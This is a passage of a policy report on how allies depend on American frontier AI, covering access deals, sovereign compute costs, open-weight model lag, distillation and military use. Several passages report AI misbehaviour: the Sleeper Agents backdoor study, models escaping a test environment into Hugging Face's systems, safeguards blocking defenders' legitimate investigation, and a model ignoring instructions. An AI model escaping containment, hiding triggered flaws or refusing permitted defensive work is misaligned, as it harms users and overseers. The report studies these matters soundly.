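Assuming that a firm shares its country's alliances misleads the closest allies most. For a country with near-complete confidence in Washington, accounting for the firm's own decisions cuts the chance of keeping access for ten years from 90 to 54 per cent. For a country with a shakier relationship, the home state is already a large risk, so the firm makes less difference. Britain or Japan might therefore gain more from studying a supplier's contract than a state already worried about American policy would.

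A second American supplier would remove most of the risk that comes from the firm. If each of two firms has a 95 per cent chance of continuing supply each year, and the ally can switch between them at once, its chance of keeping access for ten years rises from 36 to 58 per cent. More American firms could not raise it above 60 per cent, because the same government can stop them all.

These percentages are invented, and the real decisions would not be independent. A war might lead both Washington and the firm to impose limits in the same year. If they always refused in the same years, the figure would return to 60 per cent. If they never did, it would be 35 per cent, barely below the independent case. The calculation also counts a five-day suspension and a permanent one equally as failures.

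The cases in this section are all failures, so they can't be used to estimate the percentages more accurately. Ukraine was one of more than 55 partner nations with access to the imagery portal, and there is no report that any of the others lost access when Ukraine did in March 2025. Most allied customers of American technology companies get the service they paid for in most years.

### When the assumption is reasonable

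For much military work, an ally can safely rely on the assumption that a firm shares its country's alliances. No leading firm is likely to object if an army uses its model to translate manuals or schedule truck repairs. If the service stopped for a week, staff could manage despite the inconvenience, and another supplier could take over.

The assumption is also fairly safe when the home state would hurt itself by cutting off the ally. An American general commands the NATO headquarters that uses Maven, so an interruption there would disrupt American planning too. A system that only the ally uses has no such protection. A shared system would not be safe either if Washington wanted to stop the operation it supported.

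An ally that runs the model in its own data centre is less exposed to a sudden decision by the firm or its home government, provided the firm cannot disable the model remotely. The Pentagon had Claude on such terms, but few allies have a closed frontier model that way, and even those with a copy could lose access to later versions.

The assumption is weakest for surveillance, targeting and offensive cyber operations, where a firm's policies may be stricter than the ally's law. Anthropic refused to allow its own government two military uses, and most allies would have less influence over it than the Pentagon did. Segal also warns that if American policymakers politicise Washington's relationship with its firms, international partners may come to mistrust American technology.

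Musk said a presidential directive would have changed his decision about Sevastopol. An ally that wants to depend on an American firm in a war would need to agree with Washington beforehand on when the president would give such an order, because it is too late to ask once the drones are on their way.

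## What dependent states can do: access agreements and national capability

A dependent state can ask Washington and the firms to promise continued access, or build its own system as a fallback. An agreement can give it the best models, but only while the others honor it. A system on its own soil keeps running whatever others decide, though usually with a weaker model. The dollar figures below are estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski, who warn that such figures are very uncertain.

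| Remedy | What it secures | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on access to closed models | The best models on offer, while the agreement holds | Fees and political concessions | A decision by the firm or its home state to stop |
| Copy of a closed model in the state's own data centre | The version it holds | A secure data centre and a licence, if the firm will sell one | Later versions and new chips |
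| Open-weight model on domestic hardware | A fallback that nobody abroad can switch off | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The gap behind the frontier, and new chips |
| National frontier model | Independence from foreign developers | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | New chips, and the risk of falling behind anyway |

### Who got into Project Glasswing

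Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. It began in early April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all of them American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. This second criterion depends on who uses the software, so a foreign manufacturer could qualify ahead of an allied defence ministry. The *Financial Times* reported that Samsung and NATO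 were among the additions, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

Anthropic ran the selection, but it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand and did not say whether officials could reject a candidate. European Union institutions had openly demanded access. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even run evaluations.

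Ten days after the expansion, the June directive blocked foreign access to the next version, Mythos 5, and the government began to decide who could use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Allies now know which government to lobby, but an organisation that Anthropic admitted because its software is important could still lose access for reasons of American foreign policy.

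### The trusted-partner talks

Delegates at the G7 summit in Évian discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. This account comes from three unnamed diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), one of whom said that the partners could be countries or companies. If a country were the partner, its government could perhaps decide which of its hospitals and banks used the model. If Washington approved companies one at a time, its approvals might not cover an allied government's own ministries.

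The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a session on the last day. The other G7 members also brought the chief executives of their own AI companies. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) takes this as a sign that they did not want to depend on the United States. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. The leaders agreed to share data and to work towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI. These measures would help allies assess models but would not give them a right to use them.

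The Commerce Department soon used the same phrase more narrowly. The "trusted partners" it approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

A few days before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc described European allies as frustrated by Washington's swings between restricting the models and widening access, and expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. In a government test, Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, which helps explain why allies wanted it and why Washington was nervous about sharing it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. However, they could get access to the strongest closed models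 only with Washington's permission.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the broadest agreement Washington has offered its partners on AI. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg of the State Department signed the agreement's founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. By its second summit, in June 2026, it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The EU signed shortly after adopting a package of measures on "technological sovereignty", and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a way to advance that goal.

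Fable 5 was still switched off worldwide during the June summit, where India raised the matter with American officials. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, said the Americans had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance." Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, quotes only the Indian side. The understanding Krishnan described was reached in conversation, and it left an important gap because Washington could refuse India the next model without breaking its word.

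Partners may also have to choose between the United States and China. In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a draft American letter from August stating that the 35 signatories of Pax Silica's AI statement could not also join China's rival framework. Access would then depend partly on a country's relations with Beijing, which have little to do with whether it can use a model safely.

On 15 November, ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No EU member signed. The signatories proposed working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). None of the five groups would be devoted to keeping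 models available to members. The declaration is a statement of political cooperation and creates no treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

The money is uncertain too. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full $250 million would be less than a tenth of the cost of the chips in one 100,000-chip cluster. Bean, who thinks Pax Silica is still the best available forum, found few tangible results and warned that partners would lose interest without clear benefits. So far the initiative has dealt much more with what members can supply to the AI industry than with what they can count on getting from it.

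### What would make a promise credible

A home state is likely to break a promise when that is worth more than it costs. Suppose that cutting off an ally would bring the home state a benefit *G*, such as keeping a dangerous capability from leaking or winning a concession. It would lose *R* in sales and reputation. There is also a chance *q* that the ally would retaliate and do damage *D*. The cut-off is worthwhile for the home state if

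*G* > *R* + *qD*.

An ally can make a promise more credible by reducing *G* or by raising *R*, *q* or *D*. Contracts, locally held copies and bargaining power affect different parts of this formula.

Contracts deal best with ordinary commercial problems. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes that governments sign long-term framework agreements with developers, so that ministries and companies can buy access on the negotiated terms. A supplier might raise its prices, so buyers should build software that works with several models. A supplier might also divert scarce computing power to its own training runs or to customers at home. Since buyers can't stockpile AI output like oil, Leicht advises buying from data centres in several countries.

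A contract with a firm gives little protection against an export order, because the firm has to obey the law whatever it has promised. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in June usually had no contractual remedy. Even if their contracts had promised compensation, Anthropic would have paid it, not the government that gave the order, so *R* would hardly have changed for the people making the decision. Only an agreement signed by the US government can bind it, and Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate one that includes published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. A future president could abandon such an agreement, but would have to do so openly and with more notice than allies got in June.

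In April 2026, Leicht thought that reputation would restrain the home state from a complete cut-off, because such a move would destroy the country's credibility "for quite a long time". The June directive followed two months later, and 35 governments signed the American statement on AI while the directive was still in force. The directive was milder than a complete cut-off, but the episode suggests that *R* is lower than Leicht hoped, at least when customers have no better alternative.

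A copy of the model in the ally's own data centre reduces *G*. If the ally can keep running the version it has, a sudden order achieves little at first, and the two governments have months to settle their differences. Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, with corresponding contracts. Getting the copy is difficult. The developer would have to trust a foreign government to guard its most valuable files from spies, and Washington could refuse to let them leave the country. Washington might agree only if the ally accepted American inspectors or staff in the building, who could then see some of what it did with the model.

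Bargaining power raises *q* and *D*, so countries with nothing Washington wants are in the weakest position. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop held five days after the June directive. It lists scarce minerals, cheap energy, large markets and valuable local data as possible sources of leverage, but warns that a country may be able to use each only once before its customers find other suppliers. It also reports that many countries do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, mutual leverage matters more than assurances.

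The Netherlands appears to have the most leverage of any ally. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But some of their essential parts come from the United States, including light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate. Stopping sales would also take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, while a hospital that lost its cyber defences would suffer the same day. Other countries may lose leverage if Pax Silica succeeds, because its members have agreed to diversify their suppliers. A member whose leverage comes from one scarce mineral is therefore helping its main customer find substitutes.

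### Training a model and running one

Sovereign AI is AI capability that a state can keep using without the consent of another state or a foreign firm. Politicians use the term both for training a national frontier model and for running an existing model on domestic hardware, though the costs are very different.

Training frontier models is the most expensive part of building a national capability. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The leading firms are now building one-gigawatt data centres, which cost nearly $40 billion each. The chips in these centres also lose value quickly as better ones appear.

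Catching up with an older model is much cheaper. Better methods alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that reduces the compute needed more than twentyfold, which fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a model costing tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to reproduce in 2026. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model, but it cannot keep up with this year's without spending more every year.

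Most governments can afford to run a model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a special field would cost a few million more, and a staff able to test and operate the models would cost tens of millions a year. A state that spent $150 million on infrastructure, $10 million on adapting models and $30 million a year on staff would have spent $310 million after five years. That is less than a third of the lowest projected cost of training one frontier model in late 2027. The example leaves out electricity and replacement chips, but even twice the total would be less than that projection.

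For that money the state gets what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity". Much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs or deciding which updates to install first, does not need the best model, but an attacker with a better one would still have an advantage. The fallback also has to work when it is needed, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights in their own storage, have enough hardware to run them and regularly practise switching over from the foreign service. They also want organisations to use suppliers from both producer countries where possible. For a NATO defence ministry, though, buying a service from a Chinese company would create a bigger risk than it removed, so its second source would have to be a model it ran itself.

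Britain has mostly chosen to run models. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the British government does not claim in its official documents that this spending will bring the country level with the frontier.

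### What national programmes have achieved

About 70 per cent of the projects in CNAS's index of government-backed AI have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of all the projects involve an American company. Buying chips from Nvidia is different from letting Microsoft run the data centre, so a foreign partner is not always a weakness. But a state that leaves an American cloud for a national one built on American technology has often only moved its dependence from one layer to another. In the index, the UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of all the investment that governments have disclosed.

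The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, and an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Despite its spending, the UAE needs American consent to get the chips. It has become a more important customer, perhaps one Washington would hesitate to lose.

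The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, some of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have at most 500,000 processors, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single American site belonging to SpaceXAI. Europe would also import its processors and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. The gigafactories could train good models and run models for many ministries and companies, but they would not make Europe a leader.

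Japan has a narrower goal. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its approach as selective fallback, with domestic models and computing power for particular needs while the country stays part of international supply chains. Since 2024 its economy ministry has subsidised computing time for Japanese developers through the GENIAC programme. The programme gives Japan engineers who can train and adapt models, a skill that would be hard to buy during a crisis.

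France has one of the clearest military programmes. In 2024 its armed forces ministry created an agency for defence AI, AMIAD, with a budget of about €300 million a year. The ministry also ordered a classified supercomputer, cut off from the internet, for a fort outside Paris. In January 2026 it announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces use models from the French company Mistral on French infrastructure. No foreign government can switch this system off. But the ministry gave the contract for the supercomputer to the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange, ahead of the French manufacturer Atos. Accepting some American hardware in return for control over the models and data seems sensible, because a delivered computer keeps working if its maker later stops selling to France. The drawback is weaker performance. In late 2026 Mistral Large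 4 scored less than half as much as Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the Artificial Analysis index.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to an independent frontier model. The better programmes have instead given governments more control over where models run, which data they use and whose law applies.

### Galileo and the French supercomputers

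Allies have duplicated American technology before, even when Washington told them they did not need to. In 1996 the Clinton administration promised to provide the civilian GPS signal free worldwide, though the US armed forces kept the ability to deny it in a particular region. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European ministers to object to Galileo, the rival system they were planning. That same month President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe would become a technological vassal without Galileo. EU governments approved the project in March 2002.

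The Europeans doubted that a foreign military would always put their needs first, even though they did not expect a war with the United States. No assurance could remove that doubt while the same military controlled the satellites. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse with AI because the firms owe duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after its approval. Satellite navigation changes slowly enough that a system designed around 2000 was still useful by then, but a national AI model that arrived fourteen years late would be obsolete. Galileo is also useful while GPS is available, since a phone can combine signals from both to find its position more accurately. A second-best AI model may go unused until the better one becomes unavailable, which makes its funding harder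 to justify.

France had already faced an outright refusal in the 1960s. The United States did not want to help it build a hydrogen bomb, so the Johnson administration held back export licences for powerful computers, notably the Control Data 6600, that the French atomic energy commission wanted. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, and backed a new company, CII. The programme was also a response to General Electric's 1964 takeover of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker, which had alarmed French officials.

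The refusal did not achieve its aim, because France developed a hydrogen bomb with the computers it could find and tested it in August 1968. Building a computer industry that could compete with the Americans' was much harder, and the Plan Calcul failed to do it despite a decade of public money. CII sold early machines based on designs licensed from an American company, Scientific Data Systems. In 1973 it joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European alliance called Unidata, but the French government withdrew two years later and merged CII with a company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell.

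### Managed dependence, autonomy or pooling

Supporters of managed dependence accept that a state will import its best AI, and they try to make the imports reliable. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* takes this approach for Australia. Leicht makes the case more generally, arguing that countries will need AI at least as good as their rivals' to compete economically and defend themselves, and that only the United States and China can build it. Leicht considers trying to join them worse than useless because the attempt "fails extraordinarily slowly". A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will keep waiting for results, and may force its ministries to use an inferior product in the meantime.

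That warning is well founded, but it applies more to bad industrial policy than to a modest fallback. Leicht also wants secure national data centres and thinks a company such as Mistral might be worth preserving as a joint European reserve. The case for imports is weakest on trust, because an ally that followed Leicht's advice perfectly would still lose its best models if Washington ordered the firms to stop supplying them. Leicht concedes that nobody can avoid this risk entirely.

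That risk is the starting point of the case for autonomy. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes governments willing to pay more for less mature technology because they see reliance on others as a profound vulnerability. Bego thinks smaller countries have a better chance than the size of the frontier firms suggests. Rising defence budgets could help their companies grow, and if investors lost faith in the most expensive models, attention could shift to cheaper ones and to using them well. The danger is that each country builds a system that does not work with its neighbours'. This is a serious problem for members of an alliance, since their armies have to exchange maps, orders and intelligence in a war.

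Autonomy and negotiation also help each other. A state with a working fallback loses less if its supplier withdraws, so a threat to withdraw achieves less. In the formula above, *G* falls. The fallback doesn't have to match the frontier, but it must be good enough for the state to carry on without giving in to the supplier.

Pooling resources would spread the cost. No middle power alone can match the United States or China, but together they can keep "meaningful technological agency", in the words of Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Ten countries splitting a $2 billion training programme equally would pay $200 million each, about the cost of a generous national system for running models. Some countries already share computing on a smaller scale. Woodward and Rogoyski point to joint European supercomputers and a UAE-funded machine in India that uses American chips.

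The workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses a "third stack", a set of AI systems independent of both the United States and China. Organising one would be harder than the arithmetic suggests. It would work only if many governments agreed on common standards and bought together, and each would be tempted to leave for a better offer. Washington might see the project as a threat and make such offers. It already has a way to do so through Pax Silica, which Bean describes as a hub with separate bilateral agreements. Unidata collapsed in much the same way, when one government preferred a deal with an American firm.

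A shared system also gives a new decision-maker control over access. Britain helped fund and build Galileo but lost access to its secure military signal when it left the EU. It considered building a replacement but dropped the plan in 2020. States that pool an AI model would need to agree at the start who keeps a copy of the weights if a member leaves or the partners fall out. If every member held its own copy, none could cut another off from the current version, a protection Galileo could not offer.

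How much a state should give up for any of these depends on which of its tasks need the best model. The Stanford memo calls the distinction between these tasks and the rest critical, and finds that many governments have not made it. A defence ministry could learn a good deal about its own needs by switching off its foreign models for a week and doing the same work on its domestic fallback. Translation, logistics and most staff work would probably continue, if less conveniently. It makes sense to offer Washington concessions for the tasks that fail, which might well include finding flaws in software.

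## How open-weight models spread capability, and what limits them

For most dependent states, an affordable fallback is an open-weight model from another country, and the strongest of these come from China. Publishing a model's weights gives a small government a capability it could otherwise only rent, but also gives that capability to criminals and hostile armies.

### What a download gives its holder

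Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world soon have copies that the developer cannot find or delete. A firm with a closed model can watch for misuse, fix a weak safeguard, ban a customer or withdraw the product. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Z.ai acknowledged this when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

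Governments have trouble finding the copies too. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that this use often leaves no trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The committees compared this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. That equipment is easier to find than a model because inspectors can see it.

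A ministry that downloads a model has no guarantee of a better version later, and it has to do work that a closed supplier would normally do. In release notes described by Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises users to set explicit limits, so the ministry needs engineers who can write those limits and test whether they hold. Written instructions may not be enough, since the security firm Irregular found that another model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored them, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

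The holder also has to trust the model's maker, because nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave by reading its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a buyer who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have missed it.

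It is unknown whether any leading Chinese model hides something similar, but the security company CrowdStrike found a milder problem in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, and 27 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than sabotage. Disconnecting such a model from the internet stops it from sending data out, but its users still get the flawed code.

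### The hardware for a very large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. To run it at a useful speed, its holder has to keep all of them in the fast memory of AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the sum is

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, so they need at least eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each (1,400 / 192 ≈ 7.3).

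| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 192-gigabyte accelerators needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 30 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 15 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 8 |

Storing each weight in fewer bits means rounding it more crudely, which can make answers worse, though developers can limit the damage by training the model with the rounding in mind. Eight accelerators have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 136 gigabytes after the weights are loaded, mainly for the model's working record of each user's documents and questions. When many people submit long documents at once, that space runs out and users have to queue. Models of this kind use only a small share of their weights for any one token, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

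A server with eight such accelerators costs roughly half a million dollars and draws about 14 kilowatts. A hundred of these servers would cost about $50 million, within the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for a government's domestic infrastructure. The main suppliers of these accelerators, Nvidia and AMD, are American.

Smaller models need far less hardware. In September Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 160 gigabytes and fit on one accelerator, which a field headquarters could carry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

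### How far behind open models are

Lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, testers have to put models on a single scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations, with models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

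*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the earlier American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving.

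On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and included some non-public ones that no developer could have tuned a model to. On one of these, which involves rewriting working programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson identified the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. It would have been six if they had required the open model to score higher than the closed one, rather than not significantly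 lower. They think their method tends to understate the gap, because open models do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't release everything they have.

| Tester | Open-weight model or period | Capability | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best model each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
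| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The two CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 are the number of months back to its nearest American equivalents, which CAISI (2026) identified as GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 for cyber work. The last row is Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

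These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI measured an average lag in general capability of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so open models have since fallen slightly further behind. But UK AISI found that the lag in cyber work was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then shrank to between four and seven. Lee and Barry's later figure is at the top of that range, but they used different tests.

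The choice between public and private tests matters more than the trend. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A defence ministry's work resembles a private test, since no developer has seen it. A ministry planning around an open model should probably assume that the model is more than six months behind, even if the headline figure is lower.

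### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model immediately entered the top tier of public rankings and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at designing web pages and other user interfaces. A week later, before Moonshot had published the weights, British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability less favourably in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

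The first of the two tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 never managed to run its own code on any of them, while the best closed models did so about half the time. A model also earns credit for earlier stages of an attack, such as making the software crash. Including this partial credit, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, scored 24.

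The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had a route in that its designers had planted, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network with decent security would be harder to attack.

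The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ally outside Anthropic's or OpenAI's trusted programmes might therefore have got more help with an exploit from K3 than from a better American model that refused.

K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' because the testers calculated it from ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench covers browser flaws, a specialised field, and a model could be weak there but stronger elsewhere. K3 also fell between GLM-5.2 and the leaders on The Last Ones, which gives the score some support.

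K3 soon lost its place as the best open model for hacking to GLM-5.3, which CAISI in September judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Irregular's assessment was more restrained. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model but still behind the leading models.

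### How distillation shortens the lag

Chinese developers stay this close with far less computing power partly through distillation. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the good ones. This lets it start from worked solutions to problems that the leader had to learn to solve through a vast number of failed attempts.

In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek measured the benefit of training one model on another's answers. A model with 32 billion weights solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition after learning by trial and error. The same model solved 73 per cent when it learned from R1's answers instead. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is uncontroversial.

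American firms do object when the model is theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, that would cost $1.6 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training programme. Anthropic competes with the firms it accused and wants tighter controls on them, but the House Homeland Security Committee also cites federal investigations that found the same methods.

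Distillation cannot take a follower past the leader, and it works only on models the leader sells. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor performance on exploits. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for exploits, so there are few good answers to copy.

GLM-5.3's success soon afterwards complicates that explanation. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can train the skill without a teacher model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's pace is that the company is very good at its job, having released language models since 2021. The House committees think much of China's apparent progress depends on extraction. Outsiders can't tell how much skill and extraction each contribute without knowing what went into the training data. Stopping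 distillation would probably lengthen the lag, but firms as capable as Z.ai would keep improving.

### Military use

The Chinese armed forces' interest in open models is well documented, but their use of them in operations is not. The researchers who built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2 used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for the field. In October 2025 Reuters described patents, research papers and procurement notices involving DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

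Brochures and academic papers tend to present their subject favorably, and none of this shows that a Chinese unit relies on DeepSeek in the field. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) judged that China's leading models were good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning. The models' energy needs and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment, according to a Chinese summary of the report on the news site Huxiu.

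Western forces use open models too. In November 2024 the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for national security work. The Pentagon also included Nvidia's open models among its replacements for Claude. Running a model on its own hardware appeals to an army because the model keeps working when an enemy jams the satellite link, and nobody can change how it behaves during an operation.

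An open model can also do defensive work that a closed model's safeguards block. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use American frontier models to investigate, but safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used the open model GLM-5.2, Axios reports. Investigators have to handle real attack code, which makes it hard for a filter to distinguish them from attackers.

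Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but Delangue's argument works better for organisations with skilled security teams, such as a large defence ministry. These organisations are also the most likely to have the hardware.

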